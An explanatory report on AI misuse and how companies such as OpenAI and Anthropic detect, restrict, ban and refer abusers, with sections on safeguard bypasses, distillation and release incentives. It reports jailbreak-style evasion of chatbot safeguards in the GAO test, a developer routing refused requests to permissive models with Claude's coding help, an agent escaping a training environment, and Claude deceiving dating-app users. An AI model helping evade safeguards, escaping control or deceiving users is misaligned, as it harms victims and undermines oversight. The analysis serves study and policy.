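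| Where the detector runs | Malicious conversations | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million conversations | 100 | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| 100,000 conversations from suspicious accounts | 60 | 57 | About 100 | About 36% |

Checking only the suspicious accounts would miss the 40 malicious conversations elsewhere, so a company still needs some safeguards on every account. But it can be much stricter with the suspicious ones. For example, OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Monitoring for these accounts also takes in more context, to catch abuse that a single exchange might not reveal.

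A stricter limit is less severe than a ban, since someone whom OpenAI wrongly suspects can still use Astra for other work. But it may be harder to challenge than a ban, because the user may think the model is just unhelpful and not realize that OpenAI has restricted their account. OpenAI did not explain in its Astra announcement how it chooses these accounts or whether it tells their owners.

OpenAI also sets limits by age. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less practical information about weapons to users OpenAI believes are under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Constantin also reported that ChatGPT will give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person.

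The weapons rule for teenagers applies even when there is no sign of violent intent. This avoids the difficulty of judging a teenager's motives, but it also affects many who are only curious. Adults whom the age prediction system mistakes for teenagers will lose access to the same information. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company had not committed to publishing the system's error rates.

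### Investigations and bans

Some misuse is visible only when someone reviews an account as a whole. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI says that it limits access to users' information and that reviewers work under confidentiality rules.

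This review matters because someone who asks how a past attacker chose a target may be a historian, a frightened parent or a person planning an attack. The rest of the conversation often makes clear which.

Investigations can also start from evidence outside the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the think tank. A filter would have had little basis for blocking any single post, because praising a think tank is not normally misuse and the deception was about who was behind it.

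When OpenAI decides a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to cut off their access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, but the April post does not include how many do or how often they succeed.

Bans work best against people who need an account they cannot easily replace. A company that has built its product on OpenAI's API could lose its business if it were banned, so it has a strong reason to obey the rules. A fraudster who expects to lose accounts can prepare several in advance. More thorough identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return, but honest users would have to go through them too.

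A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user does next. This hardly matters with a spammer, but if the user was planning to hurt someone, OpenAI will no longer see whether the plan continues, and unless it warns somebody, perhaps nobody else will be watching.

### The government's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how these protections work together. Its investigators used the chatbots covertly in spring 2026 so that the companies could not prepare. GAO did the work for Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. It dated the report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), October 16 and released it to the public on November 18.

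GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots as of April 2026. With advice from experts, it selected two scenarios: a bombing that would cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to each scenario. It reported each chatbot's results under a letter instead of its name, so readers cannot tell which company's product produced which results.

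All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, and each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators then checked the parts of the information they could safely validate, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

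The companies' systems had therefore detected a problem but did not stop the user from continuing. A better filter might help, and so might a firmer response to the first few alarms. Returning to the same violent subject soon after a refusal sets someone apart from most users, so the company can justify a much closer look.

The tests do not show how often an attacker would succeed, because GAO reported only one result for each chatbot. It tested two chatbots in each scenario, too few to rank them fairly. Its investigators may have been more skilled or patient than a typical criminal. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

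According to GAO, the chatbots could assemble existing information into a workable attack plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests don't measure precisely how much this helps an attacker, because GAO had no second group planning the same attacks without AI. An attacker would still have to get the materials and carry out the plan without being caught. But saving weeks of research could matter for an impatient or poorly organised attacker, and it leaves the police less time to notice one.

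GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and published written comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. GAO said the officials generally told it their companies would continue to improve safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their leading models, so the test results may not apply to the new ones. GAO could repeat the tests to find out.

### When should a company warn the police?

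In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. It had not told the police, because it judged that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people.

The right decision is harder to see before such an attack than after it. The reviewers had an account with disturbing content, and most people who write disturbing things never kill anyone. But the case shows that a ban does little to prevent violence. OpenAI had stopped the person from using that account, but this did not remove the danger to the town.

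In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The April 2026 post is firmer, saying that OpenAI contacts the police whenever a chat points to a danger to other people that is both "imminent and credible." OpenAI also says its criteria are flexible, because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

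The April post does not mention Tumbler Ridge, but this flexibility addresses an obvious weakness in a strict rule, since a person who intends to kill may never tell a chatbot the date. The word "imminent" is harder to apply. The published policy does not settle what reviewers should do about someone who seems dangerous but not likely to act soon, and the attack in Tumbler Ridge came about eight months after the ban. Mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI with difficult cases.

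Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, a little over two a day. It says these referrals help disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether the company refers too few cases or too many.

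One of the two cases that OpenAI cited as support is disputed. Police in Brazil arrested a man accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. According to a news report that Rijo describes, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. A court case may still show that the referral saved the child's life.

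The chatbot's replies could matter a great deal, because a message that reads like a plan on its own might answer a question in a piece of fiction, or the chatbot might have encouraged the user. Whatever happened in Brazil, a company that reports a conversation should preserve both sides of it and make them available through the proper legal process. The dates are also a little odd. If the man served the 54 days without a break before leaving custody on August 13, he was arrested around June 20, before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200 referrals.

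The case for warning the police is strongest when only the company knows about a threat. A friend who heard a credible threat would probably feel obliged to report it, and many US states expect therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI is less able than a friend or therapist to judge what someone means, because it usually doesn't know the user, who may be inventing a character, venting anger or testing the chatbot.

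But people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone they know. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn from OpenAI's earlier post that it scanned conversations and might report them. If users expect a visit from the police, some will stop talking about violent thoughts, including people whom a calm answer might have steered towards help. A mistaken report can also do serious harm, especially where the police are violent or the courts are unfair, and OpenAI's reviewers might greatly underestimate the danger to users there.

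OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it decided not to tell the police about people at risk of harming themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. For teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts, it may instead notify the parents of signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversations. In April it was also planning to let adults choose a trusted contact who could receive an alert. These options are less intrusive than calling the police, but they would be dangerous if the person notified were the intended victim.

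The two sides disagree mainly about how well a company can recognise a clear threat, and less about whether to report one. On the evidence so far, a sensible rule would be to refer a case when there is an identifiable possible victim or a sign of real preparation, such as getting a weapon, even if the user has not named a date. Violent thoughts alone would call for a careful response and perhaps a human review. This rule would still miss some attackers. A lower threshold would catch more, but attackers are so rare that most of the extra referrals would probably concern people who were never going to hurt anyone.

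Outsiders could better judge OpenAI's threshold for referring cases to the police if they knew the outcomes. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data," but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police found credible and how many they dismissed. OpenAI could ask the police for this information, though it may not always get it.

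### Storm-2139 and the use of lawsuits

A company can also sue, which lets it act against people who never had their own account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of misusing its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. It calls the alleged network Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* sets out the accusations, which the defendants may contest.

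Microsoft alleges that members of the network collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI services, and resold the access. It divides the accused into creators, who made the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users. Some users allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the number of harmful images in the thousands and alleges that some defendants had also used stolen credentials for Google's services.

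Stolen credentials weaken several of the layers described above. The company sees a customer with a normal history, so limits for risky accounts may not apply. Banning the account punishes the victim, and the thief can switch to another stolen key. The image safeguards should still have worked, but the complaint alleges that the defendants used custom software to get around them.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and an injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that it considered essential to the operation. Most of the people Microsoft later identified live outside the United States, but Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction because the network allegedly used .org and .net web addresses, and the organisations that manage those addresses are in Virginia. An American court can therefore disrupt a service even when the plaintiff would struggle to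 collect damages from the people running it.

Soon after the case became public in January 2025, some members of the network posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft takes this as evidence that legal action can be a powerful deterrent. The reaction shows that the suit frightened some people, but they may have moved to another service or become more careful instead of stopping.

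In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of the two but can refile them. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. So far it has reported the seizure of the website, the court orders and the identification of suspects, but no damages or convictions.

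Microsoft's complaint relies mainly on laws against hacking, bypassing technical protections, trademark misuse and organised crime. Under Virginia law, it also accuses the defendants of interfering with Microsoft's property and contracts. These claims fit people who allegedly stole access and sold it. They would fit less well if a paying customer had used a jailbreak to make the same images, and Microsoft might then have had to rely more on its contract with that customer.

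Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for ordinary misuse. They make more sense against a supplier of stolen access, because one case can cut off many users at once. Microsoft's customers can make stealing access harder by keeping their keys out of public code, and Microsoft can help by looking for exposed keys and cancelling them before anyone sells them.

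## How have release choices affected real misuse?

Most of what outsiders know about how criminals and governments misuse AI comes from the companies that sell it. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published joint findings on five hacking groups linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the groups experimenting with AI. A Russian military intelligence group asked about satellites and radar, possibly for the war in Ukraine. An Iranian group drafted deceptive emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the two Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine. The companies had found no significant attack that used the models they monitored.

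OpenAI and Microsoft found these five groups by checking whether hackers Microsoft already tracked were using OpenAI's services. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and called the five a sample. This search would have missed a beginner who had become a capable hacker by using AI, so the findings are more informative about established hackers than about new ones.

### From giving advice to running attacks

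By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Nimmo and colleagues found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. For example, when ChatGPT refused to write plainly malicious code for a Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities.

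This finding is reassuring but narrow. OpenAI also banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. The users already knew how to write such emails. If AI let them write ten times as many, or write convincingly in a language they spoke badly, they could still deceive more people.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used no more hacking techniques than dozens of accounts rated medium risk. The group stood out because it had Claude link the steps and decide what to do next.

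The contrast with OpenAI's findings a month earlier probably comes partly from differences between the products. The people OpenAI described asked ChatGPT for text and code to use elsewhere. The espionage group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands, and connected it to standard security-testing software. The risk of a release therefore depends on both who can use the model and what the company lets it do.

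By September 2026, criminals and lone activists were working this way too. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described, AI did the work directly or coordinated it. People still chose the targets, decided how to profit and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

In one of these operations, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist combined stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks and published a search service on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

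Another group, whose methods and targets suggested Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

Anthropic did not find an entirely new technique in any of the operations. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. AI mainly replaced labour, which lets a small group attack more targets, including some that were not worth the effort before.

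### Is misuse getting more serious?

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk by how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1% in the second half.

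About two-thirds of the 832 users asked Claude to help them prepare attacks by developing malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network during a break-in, the activity most strongly linked to a high score.

Guru and colleagues added the points together, so someone who built working malware but never used it could still score highly. They chose this method so that Anthropic would notice such people early. It is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but the scores don't measure damage, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean there were more victims.

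They also acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the increase. The study included about 0.50 riskier accounts for every less risky one in the first half (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If attackers' behaviour had not changed, a riskier account's chance of being included, relative to a less risky one's, would have had to become roughly two and a half times as large. This is possible, since Anthropic was improving its detection and included only accounts it knew enough about to classify. But it is a large change, so attackers' behaviour probably changed too.

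Microsoft (2026) reported in November, in a summary of its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, that the volume of AI-coordinated attacks remained low and that people still directed most complex break-ins. However, the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, had occurred in early July.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave a more alarming description, in which attackers were moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google and Microsoft may both be right, because Google was describing any use of AI in an attacker's work and Microsoft was counting attacks that AI coordinated. For example, a criminal group might use AI to translate all its emails but have people carry out the break-ins.

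Sophos (2026), a security company that investigates attacks, found that AI was speeding up familiar methods and saw only limited evidence of entirely new ones. The AI developers reached the same conclusion, which is more credible because Sophos doesn't depend on their account records.

### Scams and propaganda

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to write, but propagandists still have to find an audience. Anthropic found that a French advertising company had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of those articles attracted little visible interest. Operations reached more people when state media broadcast the material. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking propagandist used Claude to prepare stories for a local radio station.

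OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compared social media posts that a propaganda operation had generated in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, mainly because some accounts posting them were more popular.

With AI, a scammer needs far fewer people to write replies. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters, while telling users that everyone was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

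Claude almost always stayed in character, even in some conversations where users disclosed a serious illness. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that users thought they were talking to a person. Better refusals would have done little to prevent the misuse. Anthropic needed to find out how the studio advertised its apps and who ran the accounts.

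### What the companies' evidence leaves out

Companies choose which cases to publish and seldom give totals. Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. This ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many scammers there are.

Anthropic came closer to a systematic count in biology. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Similar counts for fraud and hacking would be more useful than further striking cases.

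A company also sees little of what happens outside its own service. OpenAI thought a romance scam run from Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers typed, including daily reports on how much money they hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures, and scam workers may have reason to exaggerate to their supervisors.

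It is even harder to know what an attacker would have done without AI, but one of OpenAI's cases offers a rare clue. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or less convincing. By the user's account, the wider effort involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it probably didn't depend on any one chatbot.

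The companies also have an interest in how serious the problem looks. Microsoft and Sophos sell protection against attacks, while OpenAI and Anthropic want to show that they catch misuse and that their safeguards work. Even so, all four found mostly familiar methods, though a dramatic new kind of attack would have attracted more attention. Their evidence shows what attackers can do with AI, but not how much additional harm AI has caused.

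### Hosted models and stolen accounts

An attacker needs an account to misuse a hosted model, and many use somebody else's, as Microsoft alleges the Storm-2139 network did. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen access key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's name. The activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners.

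A criminal market has developed around this access. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins to sell. Google described a criminal service called Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent AI model but which relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed.

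These cases show a weakness of hosted access, but also its main advantage. Because the activist's and the dating apps' requests passed through its servers, Anthropic could investigate them, close accounts and warn other companies. If they had used an open model, its developer would probably have had no comparable record.

### Open models and the missing record

Evidence about the misuse of open-weight models is mostly indirect. OpenAI learned from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement that the wider operation ran AI models locally, especially Chinese ones. KELA, a company that sells intelligence about criminals, reports that attackers are moving from restricted models to open ones such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) lists four ways attackers get AI, according to the security company Check Point: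 abusing commercial models, stealing logins, running open models themselves and buying tools made for criminals. The list doesn't show how many attackers use each one.

Until at least August 2026, some attackers stole keys, invented identities or paid illegal resellers to use Claude, even though they could have downloaded an open model for free. This suggests that open models were not yet a full substitute. But a stolen key also provides free computing power, so some attackers may have wanted Claude mainly because someone else was paying for it.

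Open models have improved since then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the hacking level of Mythos 5 in November. If attackers respond by moving to open models, OpenAI and Anthropic may find less misuse on their own services while the total grows. **A fall in the number of cases that companies report would therefore not show that misuse had fallen.**

### Copying a restricted model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private usually hides some of the model's reasoning too. The reasoning is valuable for distillation, in which another developer sends a strong model many questions, records the responses and trains its own model to imitate them. The reasoning shows the weaker model how to reach an answer, which it may not learn from the answer alone. Distillation is common and legitimate when the stronger model's owner allows it.

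In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and it said the developers used false accounts, stolen keys and resellers to get around this. It published counts for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
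| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as if they came from its own Chinese model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If it is right, one customer, who it thought was probably connected to the Chinese military, unknowingly asked an American model to analyze surveillance data about a single person.

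OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against OpenAI's models, which began by early July. The people behind it manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI had meant to hide, without breaking into a database or cracking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

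The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. They named six companies, five of which were also on Anthropic's list, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, though they presumably relied partly on records from the American developers. Companies outside China do this too. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies "all over the world" frequently tried to extract its models' abilities.

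Anthropic and OpenAI base their accusations against competitors on account records that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic did not include replies from the companies it named. Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the copied answers improved any particular Chinese model, because a developer might collect millions of exchanges and find only some of them useful.

Distillation can enable misuse because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's answers could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even if few of the answers were about those subjects. If the new model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can use those abilities without an account. Keeping a model on company servers therefore delays the spread of its abilities less than it seems to.

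Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos, which only vetted customers can use. This makes sense because a large campaign needs many accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used more than 3,500 at its busiest. It would have struggled to get that many through vetting. So restricting access may work better against mass copying than against one person with a stolen login.

Withholding a model doesn't stop people from trying to steal access to it. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group stole other companies' access keys, but Anthropic said every attempt to reach the Claude model failed.

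### What happened when Grok edited photos for everyone

The clearest evidence that a release choice increased misuse comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to edit it. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

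The New York Times found that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, compared with about 300,000 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's estimate is higher partly because it covered a slightly longer period and counted images of men and children. Neither estimate shows how many images depicted real people without their consent.

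People could already make such images with open models and "nudify" apps, but Grok removed nearly all the effort and posted the results where the victim and everyone else in the conversation could see them. Publicity also contributed to the misuse, since Musk had shared an edited picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. That publicity could not have had the same effect if Grok had refused the requests that followed.

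On January 9, X limited Grok's public image editing to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Less than a week later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then submitted photos of themselves and colleagues to Grok, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

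The limits on X greatly reduced the number of images posted publicly, and public posting was a large part of the harm. The limits did much less to stop someone from making an image privately and sharing it elsewhere.

### When attackers switch to another model

Attackers often use more than one model, so a company that blocks them may just send them to a competitor. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to create pictures. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one.

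Anthropic reported that someone had built a platform that let dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, use American models from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. One project aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

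When Claude's filters blocked sensitive requests, the platform's developer began sending those requests to more permissive models. The developer also wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had described the work as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer returned within days.

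**Restricting a model prevents only the harm that an attacker can't do just as well with another model.** Suppose the best model would save a malicious group 100 hours of work, and the best one without effective safeguards would save it 70. Blocking the group from the best model adds 30 hours to its work. If an open model improves until it saves 95 hours, the same restriction adds only five.

Pushing people towards weaker models can help limit misuse. Anthropic found a researcher using two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, to study how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimated that the weak models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have given.

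Switching between AI providers also gives more than one company a chance to notice misuse. OpenAI banned an influence operation in 2024, and its investigators recognised the same people when Anthropic reported on them the following year. Nimmo and colleagues credited Anthropic's prompt and detailed reporting for this discovery. Microsoft promised in 2024 to notify other AI providers when it saw known attackers using those providers' services, which could make such discoveries more common.

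### Did the safeguards on Fable and Mythos work?

Anthropic reported that only one of the misuse cases it published in September involved Fable or Mythos. That case involved distillation and was presumably Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities. This result is consistent with Anthropic's safeguards working, but there are other possible explanations.

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Fable only went on sale in June, so groups had little time to adopt it. The section on hacking describes six groups in detail. Suppose each had only a 10% chance of using Fable, because it was new and because stolen keys and existing tools already worked with older models. There would then be about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six used it, even without special safeguards. If each group had a 25% chance, the figure would be about 18%.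 Finding no cases among the six is therefore weak evidence that safeguards prevented misuse.

Mythos had even fewer potential misusers, because Anthropic had vetted its customers. Some misuse may also have escaped notice. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April used it for about two weeks, according to Bloomberg, though apparently not for attacks. A more careful intruder would have tried to look like an ordinary security tester.

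The best evidence that Fable's safeguards helped is that Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff give up on the model after the safeguards made their attempts less useful. The staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they thought these had weaker protections. So Zhipu could still collect material about hacking from other models, including an older one from Anthropic.

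Anthropic could provide a better test once Fable has been on sale for a full year. It would need to publish how many accounts it banned for each model and how much people used each one, so that readers could compare ban rates.

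## Do competition, law and government change what the companies do?

Honest customers can switch to a less restricted model, as Zhipu's staff did. A company that delays a model for more testing, or adds filters that interrupt legitimate work, may therefore lose business to a less careful competitor.

### Why each company wants to release first

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a new model, and each could spend another three months improving its safeguards. If both wait, they divide the market and face fewer scandals. If only one waits, the other wins most of the new customers. If neither waits, they divide the market again, but criminals misuse both models more. The table gives each outcome a made-up value, with A's result first.

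| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by releasing now. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI in July, reporting that industry leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

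Real companies release many models, which makes waiting easier. Suppose B waits as long as A does, but never waits again once A has released early. By releasing early, A would get 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. A therefore does better by waiting if it values each round more than half as much as the one before.

This works only if B can tell what A did, and B can't tell from a launch date how carefully A tested. It also fails if A thinks a single lead could be decisive, perhaps because the new model will speed up A's own research. And it fails if a third company releases early whatever A and B do.

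Competition can reward caution. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, this would raise the value of waiting.

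Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's competing at the front encourages others to race, when it could set the same example from second place.

### How long will OpenAI wait alone?

OpenAI has stopped some of its work, at least briefly, although the dilemma in its simplest form predicts that no company will stop on its own. It released Astra some weeks late and paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the company's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent escaped from a training environment. Its leaders later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost."

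Each of these pauses followed an accident or a finding that Astra might be Critical, so they don't show whether OpenAI would give up months of sales because of a danger nobody had yet seen. The sales at stake were large. About a week after Astra's launch, so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On this evidence, competition limits the length of OpenAI's pauses more than it prevents them.

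OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a less careful competitor releases a comparably dangerous model. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's, and it must share information showing that they are.

The marginal-risk argument is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience honest users if attackers can get the same help from a competitor. Even then, OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety."

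That condition slows the race, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model at 5. OpenAI could then go down to just above 5. If the competitor had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going below OpenAI. But if a third developer without such a clause releases a model at 1, both of them could go down to just above 1. **The clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer with a comparable model.**

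Such a developer may already exist. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests in November and refused none of the tasks, and anyone can download it. OpenAI would still find it hard to justify relaxing Astra's safeguards to a similar level. Astra completed a simulated network attack that Kimi could not, so relaxing them would raise the overall risk. The argument would be easier to make for a weaker OpenAI model.

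Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without the announcement that the clause requires, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, which would be a good opportunity to set minimum safeguards that don't depend on competitors.

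### Three dismissed safety researchers

A company that decides for itself when a model is safe depends on employees willing to object. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

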